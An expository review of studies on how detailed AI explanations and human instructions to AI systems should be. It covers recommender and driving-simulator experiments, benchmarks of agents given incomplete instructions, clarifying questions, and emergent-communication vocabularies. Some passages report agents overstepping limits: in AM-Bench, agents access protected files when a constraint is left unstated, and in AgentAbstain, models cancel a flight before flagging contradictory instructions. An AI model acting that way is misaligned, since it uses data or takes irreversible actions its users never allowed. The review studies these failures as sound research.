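The recommender worked in two stages. It searched the records of about 200,000 people for listeners with similar tastes and took artists from their playlists. It then used 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, to predict which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people with no background in computer science received explanations on paper, in one of four versions:

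| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree that approximates them | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A one-feature rule that approximates them | 15 | Yes | Yes |

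Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from people given the fullest version, while most people given the medium version scored near the bottom. People given the sound but incomplete version also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best.

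Completeness seemed to help people more than soundness. Participants with the two most complete versions named an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and named fewer that it didn't use. Those who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them. They looked at the process overview about half as often as people who saw the one-feature rule, and were more than twice as likely as other participants to express uncertainty or ask for more information.

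People who saw the one-feature rule reported more mental demand, and the three lowest trust scores came from this group. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning loudness. The distrust was reasonable, because the system also used other features. Yet this group was the most positive about whether studying the explanations was worth the effort. A designer who asked only that question would have picked the version people trusted least.

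With four or five people per version, chance could account for much of this. The medium version also differed from the fullest in several ways, including the lack of an overview. Participants seldom referred to the overview, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The medium version may have failed because the researchers had removed the most useful sheet, in which case the result is little evidence about medium detail in general.

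People doubted that the explanation was complete even when it was. Every participant had a full list of the features the system used, but at some point each assumed that it also used a feature that wasn't on it, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One reread the list several times before asking whether the system used lyrics.

### Coarse and specific words in a self-driving car

Kulesza's four versions differed in many ways besides granularity. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) came closer to varying only how specific the words were. Its 39 participants wore a virtual reality headset in a driving simulator and took two automated rides of about four minutes each. A voice announced what the car detected and why it acted.

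On one ride the voice used coarse terms. A traffic light of any color was a "traffic sign", a pedestrian was a "road user", and bicycles, motorbikes and cars were all "vehicles". On the other it used specific terms, as in "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane." Participants then rated each ride on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | Coarse terms | Specific terms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
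| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 0.87 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 0.42 |
| Wish to take over the driving | 2.79 | 3.31 | 0.037 |

The level of detail in the car's explanations made no clear difference to how safe or anxious passengers felt, but specific terms made them more inclined to take over the driving. Having a driving license made no significant difference to this inclination. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers who understood the car's reasoning could compare it with what they would have done themselves, and one participant gave this as the reason for wanting control.

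It is unclear whether the effect is good or bad. The simulated car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions, so its passengers had little to gain by taking over. But the same inclination could save a life if a car were about to hit someone. Participants couldn't take over, so the experiment couldn't test whether specific explanations help people step in at the right moments.

The specific terms also exposed a mistake. To build in an error rate of about 5%, the researchers had the voice call a car a van in one of the 22 announcements. Coarse terms would have hidden this, because cars and vans are both vehicles, but a passenger deciding how far to trust the car might want to know that it confuses the two. The error did not affect the driving, and one harmless error is not enough to show how passengers would react to more serious ones.

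Some passengers found the coarse terms confusing, and one began to doubt the car because it mentioned a "traffic sign" without giving the color of the light. A green light is also a "traffic sign" in this vocabulary, so the term leaves out the detail that explains why the car stopped. Calling a motorbike a "vehicle" loses much less information, since the car would have stopped for a van too. The coarse ride used both kinds of simplification, so we can't determine from the ratings which one mattered.

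Omeiza and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation reassured passengers, and many participants did say that the explanations made them feel safer. But no ride went without explanations, so the researchers couldn't measure how much difference the explanations made.

### Choosing details for a particular listener

The details worth including depend on the listener as well as the question. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program, which they call the speaker, to adapt its explanations of an image classifier to the listener. The speaker produces a short list of claims about the image, such as whether a bird has a striped wing. A listener who can't see the image has to guess the classifier's answer from these claims.

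The speaker first produces several candidate lists for each image, and the researchers rank them by

score = fidelity + α × P(answer | claims)

Fidelity is the share of claims that are true of the image, except that a correct negative claim, such as "no stripes", counts for only 0.4 of a positive one because it is easy to find. A list with three correct positive claims, two correct negative ones and one error therefore has a fidelity of (3 + 2 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.63. P(answer | claims) is the probability that the listener gives to the classifier's answer after receiving the claims. As in the Rational Speech Acts model, the speaker gets credit for being understood, and α sets the weight of that credit.

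The researchers then adjust the speaker to favor the lists that ranked higher, retrain a simulated listener on the new lists, and repeat. When α is 0, the speaker ignores the listener and only tries to be accurate. In the main experiments α was 0.2, which already made a large difference to how often simulated listeners guessed the classifier's answer:

| Images | Possible answers | Claims | Speaker ignores the listener | Speaker considers the listener |
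|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13% | 53% |
| Everyday scenes and objects | 300 | 12 | 34% | 67% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 85% | 99% |

The improvement came from choosing better claims rather than making more of them. An accurate speaker can list only facts that are true of dozens of species, which leaves the listener with dozens of possible answers.

The speaker can also adapt to different vocabularies. For the X-rays, the researchers simulated a doctor who prefers medical findings and a patient who prefers everyday terms. The everyday vocabulary merges similar findings, so it is coarser as well as more familiar. The speaker learned to use each listener's preferred terms without lowering the listener's accuracy. But both listeners were neural networks whose preferences the researchers chose, so we can't conclude that real patients would understand the explanations.

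The researchers also tested the bird explanations on 40 people, who each answered 20 questions by reading a list of claims and choosing among five species. Participants were more accurate when the speaker adapted its claims to the listener, especially when it kept to the head, coloring and patterns, which most people find easier to judge than the shape of a bill. The benefit can carry over to people, but it would probably be smaller for an ordinary set of birds, because the researchers picked species on which the simulated listeners had done best.

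Someone who can guess a classifier's answer doesn't necessarily know how it reached that answer. The claims describe the bird, and the speaker can include one that didn't affect the classifier's decision. In Kulesza's terms, such a claim is true of the picture but unsound as an account of the system. A user who learns that the bird has a red head still can't tell whether the classifier relied on the head or on the branch behind it. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest limiting the claims to concepts that affect the classifier's predictions.

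Explanations of how a classifier decides can become very long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) gives an example in which a method explains the answer "bedroom" as a weighted combination of 37 visual concepts, and warns that people may find such explanations overwhelming. Some of the 37 concepts were also harder for a model to learn than "bedroom" itself, and the results depended heavily on which labeled images the researchers used to find the concepts. A long list of fine concepts can therefore seem to describe the classifier more accurately than it does.

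### What people prefer and what helps them

People often say they want more detail. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 participants information about the data used to train AI systems, either as a summary or in detail. Participants preferred the detailed version. It made them feel they understood the system better and made them trust it more, although it took more mental effort. The researchers conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimizing it.

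Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious in a later discussion of the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, where they warn that people can become more confident in their understanding without understanding more. They had tried to measure real understanding by asking participants to describe each system's advantages and disadvantages. But participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information, which made their answers hard to score. Many also read only parts of the detailed version, perhaps the parts that fitted their first impressions.

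Summaries sometimes left participants unsure about the system. Someone who has read only a summary should be unsure, though a designer who wants satisfied users would count this as a failure. An explanation that makes users confident is harmful if it leads them to rely on a system they would otherwise have checked.

In a sleep medicine study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions in recordings of patients' sleep. An AI system helped them either from the start or as a check after their own first attempt. When it helped as a check, showing the reasons for its suggestions improved the typical participant's accuracy on individual disruptions by about 30% compared with showing the suggestions alone. Most participants still preferred help from the start, which was faster.

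This preference is understandable for people with many recordings to get through, and the same professionals overwhelmingly wanted to see the system's reasons. The study compared the presence and timing of explanations, so it can't show how detailed they should be. It does show why asking users which version they like isn't enough, since they may weigh time against accuracy differently than a patient would.

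These experiments show even less about whether detail helps people correct a system. Participants in the grid experiment planned a path using what they had learned about the reward function, and those in the bird study guessed a classifier's answer. Neither task required them to find and fix a fault. Kulesza and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which people gained more control over a music recommender as they came to understand it better. But a human instructor had taught them how the recommender worked, so the study doesn't show that an automatic explanation could have done the same.

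### Moderate detail and detail on request

The advice to give a moderate amount of detail assumes that understanding rises with detail up to a point and then falls. None of these experiments found such a peak. In the grids, participants did better as distortion fell, but even the finest maps had only about eight groups. Kulesza's medium explanations did worse than the fullest ones, and Anik and Bunt compared only two levels, too few to reveal a peak. Crowdsourced experiments on classification models give some support for a balance, since people estimated a model's predictions better when explanations combined coarse and fine concepts.

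"Moderate" is also vague unless the extremes are specified. Six claims about a bird are moderate compared with 37 concepts for a bedroom, but all six can be useless if the speaker ignores its listener. Leaving out a detail as small as a traffic light's color can remove the reason for a car's behavior. Designers would do better to ask what the user needs to predict or decide, and then cut whatever doesn't affect that. Kinney and Lombrozo's studies of causal descriptions suggest the same approach.

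Showing detail on request lets users choose how much to read, but someone who reads only the first line of an explanation may miss a fact that would have changed their mind. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen recommends showing detail this way, known as progressive disclosure, for AI answers and long-running agents. His *Progressive Disclosure* cites four decades of evidence that it helps beginners learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts only have to make an extra click. But the pattern comes from software features and settings, where someone who never opens the advanced menu usually loses little.

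Anik and Bunt tested the approach directly by hiding parts of some explanations until participants asked for them. This didn't reliably reduce mental effort, and it had no meaningful effect on trust or on how well people thought they understood the system, though participants felt they had learned more. With 32 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a slight reduction in effort, but it gives designers no reason to expect one.

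The main difficulty is that users have to realize that something is missing. The cook who is told "*Amanita*" and doesn't know the genus has no particular reason to ask which species it is. In the music study, participants had an overview of the process in front of them but rarely used it, perhaps partly because it stayed the same while each new song came with a new explanation. Kulesza and colleagues suggest reversing the usual order by starting with a concrete example and letting people "drill up" to the general process, but they didn't test this.

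Evidence for matching detail to expertise is also thin. Kraft and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from AI explanations and experienced ones gained no significant benefit. This suggests that expertise affects who needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that beginners need coarser ones. The doctor and patient who received different X-ray explanations were simulated. A real patient might want the exact medical term to look it up, and a busy doctor might want only the broad finding.

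None of these experiments tested explanations written by a language model in conversation. The music and driving studies used fixed sheets and templates, and Teneggi and colleagues limited their speaker to a list of approved claims, partly because free text could contain misleading statements that are harder to check. Conversation makes it easier to ask for a particular detail, since users don't have to find the right page or button. It could also let the system ask what the user is trying to decide before it chooses a level of detail.

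## Experiments on broad and detailed instructions to machines

Success is easier to check for an instruction than for an explanation, because researchers can compare what the system did with what the person wanted. Early experiments tested whether machines could follow broad instructions at all. Models have become much better at this, and recent experiments test what models do when an instruction leaves out something that matters.

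### Inferring the level of a command

Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* that a robot should work out how detailed each command is. Earlier systems assumed that every command was equally detailed. The paper gives the example of an expert forklift operator who told a trainee to "grab a pallet", to center the forks and to "tilt back a little bit", all within thirty seconds.

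Their robot moves objects between colored rooms and plans at three levels:

| Level | Example of a command |
|---|---|
| Fine | "Turn and move one spot to the right." |
| Middle | "Go to door, enter red room, push chair to green room door." |
| Coarse | "Bring the chair to the blue room." |

Given a command c, the robot looks for the level l and the goal m that are most probable together. Two of the three neural networks that the researchers tried split this probability into two parts:

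P(l, m | c) = P(l | c) × P(m | l, c)

Suppose the network is given the instruction "Bring the chair to the blue room" and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the coarse level and, at that level, 0.8 to the goal "chair in the blue room". That level and goal together score 0.72. The robot then plans from the chosen level down, working out the finer steps of each subtask as it needs them.

Inferring the level together with the goal made the robot's interpretations more accurate and its responses faster. The robot responded within one second on 90% of the tasks, while the comparison systems took more than twenty seconds on half of them. A planner that considers every step has far more possibilities to search.

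The researchers fixed the three levels and the possible goals in advance, and assumed that each command belonged to exactly one level. The robot therefore had to recognize which listed goal a person meant, but did not have to decide what would count as a tidy room.

### Drawing instructions at four levels

People invent their own abstractions when they want to save effort. *Draw Me a Flower* (Lachmy, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2021) collected examples with a drawing game called Hexagons. One person sees a picture on a board of 180 hexagonal tiles and writes instructions for copying it onto an empty board. The only basic action is to paint one tile in one of eight colors, but the pictures contain patterns that allow shorter descriptions. One picture of two-colored columns takes 18 instructions if the writer describes each half-column separately, but only two if the writer describes the first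 column and then asks for it to be repeated across the board with the colors alternating.

The researchers collected 4,177 instructions and sorted a sample of 446 into four levels:

- No abstraction, such as "Paint the third hexagon in the sixth column green" (39%).
- Low, for straight lines of tiles (11%).
- Middle, for other objects, such as a red flower (23%).
- High, for operations on whole objects, such as repeating a row of flowers with the colors reversed (27%).

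They scored each attempt with F1, which combines the share of painted tiles that were correct with the share of correct tiles that were painted. If an instruction calls for five tiles and someone paints seven, three of them correctly, the shares are 3/7 and 3/5, and the F1 score is 50%.

The best model that relied on the instructions alone scored 46%, compared with 82% for people. The gap was much wider for abstract instructions. On the sorted sample, people scored 88% on instructions with no abstraction and 84% on the most abstract ones, so the abstract instructions were clear enough for a human reader. The models scored about 38 points lower on the two more abstract levels than on instructions with no abstraction. Their successes at the highest level were mostly on instructions that required no painting or involved common objects such as flowers.

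Newer models have closed most of this gap. Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, gave the full set of instructions for each picture to several models and compared three ways of working. The models either listed the tiles to paint, wrote an ordinary program in Python, or wrote a program using a library of 41 functions that the researchers had designed for this game. The library has functions for shapes, reflections, neighboring tiles and similar concepts. These are the F1 scores of two of the stronger models:

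| Method | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Listing tiles | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary Python | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| Python with the library | 83.1% | 85.3% |

With the library, both models scored slightly above the earlier human figure of 82%. The comparison is rough, because the human figure is an average over single instructions and the models' scores are for finished pictures. The library did not change scores on instructions with no abstraction, but raised them by up to 21 points at the two highest levels of abstraction. It seems to have helped by supplying concepts at the level the writers had used. A slightly newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, needed the library much less, scoring 83.9% with only basic drawing functions and 86.1% with the full library.

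Models were less reliable at designing a library themselves. In one attempt, GPT-5.1 treated the hexagonal board as a rectangular grid. Seven of its ten functions, including the one for finding a tile's neighbors, depended on this mistake and painted the wrong tiles without producing an error. This attempt scored 70%, which was worse than using no library. Another attempt under the same conditions got the geometry right and scored 81.6%.

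### What agents learn from coarse instructions

A system can also succeed on a broad instruction without paying much attention to it. In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated household robots on 20 tasks, with instructions at several levels of detail for each task. The most detailed instructions cover about one action each, such as soaking a rag. A coarser instruction, "clean a shoe", covers fetching the rag, soaking it and wiping the shoe.

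The researchers measured coarseness by "width", the largest number of facts a robot must keep track of at once to carry out an instruction. Cleaning the first shoe has a width of three, because the robot must hold the rag, keep it wet and reach the shoe. Cleaning a second shoe without dirtying the first raises the width to four. Success was lower when width was greater, for both short and long tasks. The number of words, objects or verbs in the instruction was not consistently related to success. The most detailed instructions averaged 41 words and the coarser ones between 33 and 42, which is further evidence that length is a poor guide to level of detail.

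When the researchers trained and tested robots with instructions at the same level of detail, success was high for detailed instructions, fell for medium ones, and rose again for coarse ones. The rise is surprising because coarse instructions leave the robot more to work out. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robots learned to guess the task from what they saw. A coarse instruction covers several finer ones, so its probability given the scene is the sum of theirs, which makes it easier to predict. For example, in a room with a rag and dirty shoes, the robot could guess most of the instruction "clean the shoes" from the scene.

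Tests without instructions support this explanation. When the instructions were removed, success rates fell by 36.3 percentage points for robots trained on detailed instructions, but by only 20.0 for those trained on coarse ones. In another test, robots trained on coarse instructions succeeded 15.6% of the time when told only the final goal and 12.8% of the time when told nothing. Such a robot can appear to follow instructions until someone asks for something other than what it would do anyway.

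Training on a mixture of levels worked better than training on a single level. Robots trained only on detailed instructions succeeded on 35% of the most detailed tests, but on only 11% of tests with a width of two. Robots trained on a mixture that favored detailed instructions succeeded on 50% and 49% of these tests, respectively, and relied more on the language. The models were small and followed sentences built from templates, so the exact pattern may not hold for large language models. But the experiment gives a reason to distrust success on broad instructions when the setting makes the task obvious.

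### How people adjust to the machine

People change how they talk when they don't know what a machine can understand. In a 2020 experiment by Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues, 20 users could teach a system new high-level commands, but they mostly used low-level ones, which are slower but more predictable. Teaching a command takes immediate effort and helps only if the user needs it again and trusts the system to apply it properly.

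Users of language models face the opposite difficulty. Almost any request produces something, so it is hard to learn which requests work. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the problem of abstraction matching, in which a user who knows what they want must phrase it at a level of detail the system can reliably act on. Examples such as "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" don't teach this well, because users can't tell from them whether the assistant would also answer a question about their boss's calendar.

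The researchers' solution, grounded abstraction matching, shows users their own request in words that match what the system did. They built it into Microsoft Excel for people with little or no training in programming. It works in four steps:

1. The user makes a request, such as "Create a new column with the year."
2. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, turns the request into a Python program, which runs and displays its result.
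3. The system translates the program back into plain language, in a consistent format, without showing the code.
4. The user reads this version and can edit it and send it back as a new request.

The restated request might specify, for example, which column the dates came from and how the program extracted the year. It resembles an explanation, but it must also work as a command that reliably produces the same action. Liu and colleagues say it is meant to show users how to request the action that the system inferred from their original wording.

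In an experiment with 24 people, some used this system and others used one that gave general advice on writing requests, drawn from established guidelines. Those who saw their requests restated better understood what the system could do and what kind of language it needed. They also recovered better when it failed and felt more confident and in control. The improvement in recovery is the most convincing result, because people can become more confident without understanding more, as Anik and Bunt warned about detailed explanations.

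The benefit may not carry over to other systems. Users learned the level of detail that suited one program built on one model. Liu and colleagues warn that people who use several such systems could confuse their slightly different "dialects". Current models also interpret a wider range of requests than Codex did, so users have less need to learn special phrasing. They may still want a restatement to check that the system has understood them.

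### When a broad instruction is harmless

A broad instruction can be complete. A request to organize a folder, for example, needs no more detail if the user would be happy with any arrangement the system is likely to choose. An instruction is underspecified when, even with its context, it leaves open several actions that differ in ways the user cares about.

It is hard to tell from an instruction's wording alone which kind it is, so Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested instructions by running AI agents on them. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. The researchers took complete instructions from three existing benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information, and had agents attempt each shortened version several times. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some attempts succeeded but the results varied,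 and "benign" if the agents reliably filled in the missing information.

The researchers produced 233 shortened instructions for a set of simulated office tasks, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. The results show that the same kind of edit can be harmless in one task and cause another to fail. The proportions don't measure how often broad instructions cause trouble in ordinary use, because the method deliberately favored information that was important and hard to guess.

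The remaining 18 instructions had become complete instructions for a different task. For example, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out perfectly and still return a list the user didn't want. The researchers excluded these cases, which was reasonable for a study of whether agents notice gaps. But they may be the hardest cases for a user to catch, since nothing in the shorter instruction suggests that it is incomplete.

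A request that seems complete can also contain a granularity mismatch. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a database agent to show "churned users", meaning customers who have left. The agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, but the organization uses another definition. Adding detail elsewhere in the request would not fix this.

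Verbs such as "clear" and "finalize" can cause the same problem. Clearing a list of messages could mean marking them as read, archiving them or deleting them, and finalizing a contract could mean correcting its formatting or sending it to be signed. Whether the choice of meaning matters depends on whether the user can undo the resulting action.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

An agent's response to an incomplete instruction depends on what is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and each of the other six leaves the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version asks for a precise count of the lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal names the file without saying what to produce.

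The researchers ran five models, each in four different harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its information and runs its tools. With three attempts at each version, this made 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it kept to the constraints:

| What the instruction lacked | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
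| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. An unclear constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points.

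Both large drops partly reflect how the researchers scored the runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal counted as not completing the task. The researchers also judged agents by the full set of constraints, including any that the instruction left out, and provided tools that broke these constraints, such as ones for reading protected information. The 4.7% is therefore how often agents kept to constraints they hadn't been told about, compared with 98.7% when the instruction included the constraints.

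The difference still matters to users. If an agent doesn't know the goal, it will often produce nothing useful, and the user will notice. If it doesn't know a constraint, it can deliver a report that looks right but draws on files it should never have opened. To discover this, the user has to check how the agent made the report.

Runs with unclear context also used about 67,000 more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than runs with complete instructions. The researchers suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources.

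### Clarifying questions

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask the user, but it must first notice that something is missing. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on complete instructions. This assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing. The estimated share of runs that completed the task within the constraints rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

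When a constraint was missing, answers would have helped so little mainly because agents rarely asked questions. If the tasks they asked about were as hard as the others, these gains imply that agents asked in about 30% of runs with a missing goal and about 4% of runs with a missing constraint. How often agents asked depended on the harness as well as the model. Across the incomplete versions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

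Pu and colleagues gave agents a simulated user who could answer questions about information missing from their instructions. On 100 tasks that involved choosing among many tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every task when the instructions were complete, on 47% when they were incomplete, and on 78% when they were incomplete but it could ask questions. Asking also raised other models' success rates, though rarely to the level they reached with complete instructions.

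Asking more questions didn't always improve results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions on these tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 500 questions in 300 runs and Sonnet asked 186. According to an AI judge, the most common fault for most models was badly phrased questions, especially several questions bundled into one.

The researchers then told Sonnet different things about the user's availability. The gains here are in the average share of each task's checkpoints that it passed, which was 39.3% without questions:

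| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

Sonnet asked the busiest user 124 questions, which gained about 0.13 points each. With no description of the user, it asked 62 more, which gained about 0.11 points each. For the user who was waiting, it asked another 80 beyond that, which gained about 0.03 points each. An agent that keeps asking will therefore spend more and more of the user's time on details that make little difference.

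Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", can be more harmful than deleting it. The vague phrase can lead agents to make a confident wrong guess, while deleting the detail may make the gap easier to notice. This seems to conflict with AM-Bench, where nobody answered the agents' questions and missing information led to less success than ambiguous information in every case. With the estimated effect of answers included, agents did better with missing goals than with ambiguous ones (36.6% versus 31.6%), but still did worse with missing context and constraints than with ambiguous ones. The advantage of an obvious gap therefore depends on whether the agent asks about it and gets an answer.

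An agent that always asks for clarification would do well on a test that contained only incomplete instructions. To prevent this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 263 pairs of tasks in *AGENTABSTAIN*. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always asks earns zero.

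None of the 17 models got more than 60% of the pairs right. Scores ranged from 19% to 53% for ambiguous actions, one of the benchmark's eight categories, and from 34% to 69% for missing details. Across all categories, models were right on 81% of the versions where they should act and 59% of those where they should not, so they erred mainly by acting when they should not have. Some newer models were better than earlier ones at completing tasks but worse at holding back. The overall tendency to act is clear, but small differences between models mean little because each model attempted each task only once.

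### Choosing between asking, restating and acting

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Pu and colleagues propose that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user, including the delay and any loss of trust. In a simple version of this rule, an agent asks if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that its reading is wrong and an answer would correct it, L is the loss from acting on the wrong reading, and c is the cost of the question.

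Suppose an agent is tidying a folder and there is a 5% chance that the user wants to keep the duplicates where they are. Answering a question would take the user 30 seconds. If the agent moves the duplicates to another folder, putting them back takes a minute, so the expected loss is 3 seconds and the question isn't worth asking. If the agent deletes them permanently and the user would need eight hours to redo the lost work, the expected loss is 24 minutes and the agent should ask. It could also avoid the question by moving the files instead, since the safer action has almost no downside.

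Agents don't yet seem to make this distinction reliably. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that only required information. Seven models also canceled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the new booking first would have left the original flight in place.

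Restating the request has an advantage over asking, because the agent doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong. An agent that is confident in the wrong definition of "churned users" won't ask about it, but the user can spot the mistake if the restatement says "users who haven't logged in for 30 days". A restatement has to be more specific than the request wherever the request is ambiguous, yet short enough to read. It also takes some of the user's attention every time, even when the agent has understood correctly.

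The timing of the restated request also matters. In the spreadsheet study, Liu and colleagues showed it after the program had run, which was fine because the user could edit it and try again. An agent that sends emails or deletes files would have to show it beforehand and wait for approval, which uses up some of the time that delegating the task was meant to save.

Neither asking questions nor restating the instruction deals well with constraints that the user forgot to mention. Agents seldom ask about them, and a restatement helps only if it says which files and tools the agent will use. Huang and colleagues advise users to first state what the agent may do and which data it may access. Agents in AM-Bench complied almost perfectly with stated constraints, which supports this advice. But nobody can list every unwanted action in advance, so limiting what an agent can access may be safer than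 relying on the instruction. None of these experiments compared asking, restating and acting immediately, using the same tasks and real users. Users might tire of reading restatements as quickly as they tire of answering questions.

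## Training agents whose vocabulary can be made finer or coarser

Asking questions and restating requests help when a system's concepts are already fixed. In a field called emergent communication, researchers have also trained artificial agents that start with no words and develop a vocabulary by working together. Because the vocabulary forms during training, they can control how finely it divides things.

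Without control over the granularity of their vocabulary, agents may use a separate signal for every shade of color, where people would use a few words. One remedy is to limit the number of signals, but then someone has to choose the number in advance. In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (2022), Tucker, Levy and colleagues instead gave agents plenty of signals and penalized them for complexity. They called this method the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB).

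### From an input to a signal

VQ-VIB trains two neural networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees something the listener needs to know about, such as a color, and sends one signal from a list called the codebook. Each signal is a point in a space, and training moves these points around. The speaker picks a signal in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the input into a bell-shaped probability distribution over the space.
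2. The speaker draws a random point from this distribution.
3. It sends the signal nearest to that point.

The listener then acts on the signal, for instance by choosing between two colors. A separate decoder network tries to reconstruct the input from the signal alone.

The random draw lets training make the vocabulary coarser. The speaker sends different signals for orange and yellow if their distributions are narrow and far apart, but often sends the same signal if the distributions are wide and overlap. The complexity penalty pulls every distribution toward the same standard bell curve, and if they all matched it exactly, the signals would carry no information.

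### The three weights

Training looks for the networks and codebook that maximize

λU × utility − λI × distortion − λC × complexity

Utility measures how well the listener does its task. Distortion measures how far the decoder's reconstruction is from the input, so reducing it makes the signals more informative whatever the task. Complexity is again the mutual information between input and signal, but the method penalizes an upper bound that is easier to compute. The researchers set the weights on these three terms.

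Utility and informativeness can favor different concepts. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) imagine a passenger who has only two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. Suppose all angles are equally likely and the tenth closest to the center count as driving straight. The words "straight" and "veering" then give the driver all the information the task requires, but only 0.47 bits about the angle. "Left" and "right" give a full bit about the angle but no information about whether the car is going straight, though they could be useful for another task, such as making a turn.

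The weights also affect how fine the best vocabulary is. Take the wood with eight equally likely mushroom species, two of them deadly. Let utility be the share of mushrooms that the cook correctly eats or throws away, and let distortion be the cook's remaining uncertainty about the species, in bits. With λU at 1, the scores are as follows, and higher is better:

| λI | λC | "A mushroom" | "Edible" or "deadly" | The species |
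|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.50 |

The last two vocabularies have equal utility, because the cook makes every decision correctly with either. Naming the species is better if informativeness is given a small weight, while "edible" or "deadly" is better if there is a small penalty for complexity. With a large enough penalty, the best choice is to say only "a mushroom" and let the cook eat everything, because a poisoning lowers this measure of utility no more than a wasted mushroom does.

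### What changing the weights did

In one of Tucker and colleagues' tests, the speaker saw a target on a map and sent one signal to a listener that had to walk there without seeing the target. The speaker could choose from 100 signals. Raising λC, with nothing else about the agents or the map changed, made the speaker's vocabulary coarser. It used fewer signals, and each covered a larger region. The 2025 paper compares this to telling someone "north" instead of giving GPS coordinates.

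Raising λI, with no penalty on complexity, made the agents learn faster and end up closer to the target, even though they were already rewarded for reaching it. The researchers' explanation is that informative signals help two agents develop a shared understanding, which makes it easier to coordinate.

They also trained agents to communicate about the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey. Varying λC produced a range of vocabularies, some with as few as five signals. The researchers then found the agent vocabulary most similar to each of the survey's 110 languages. The average dissimilarity was 0.16, compared with 0.42 for agents trained only for utility and 0.18 for the theoretically optimal vocabularies.

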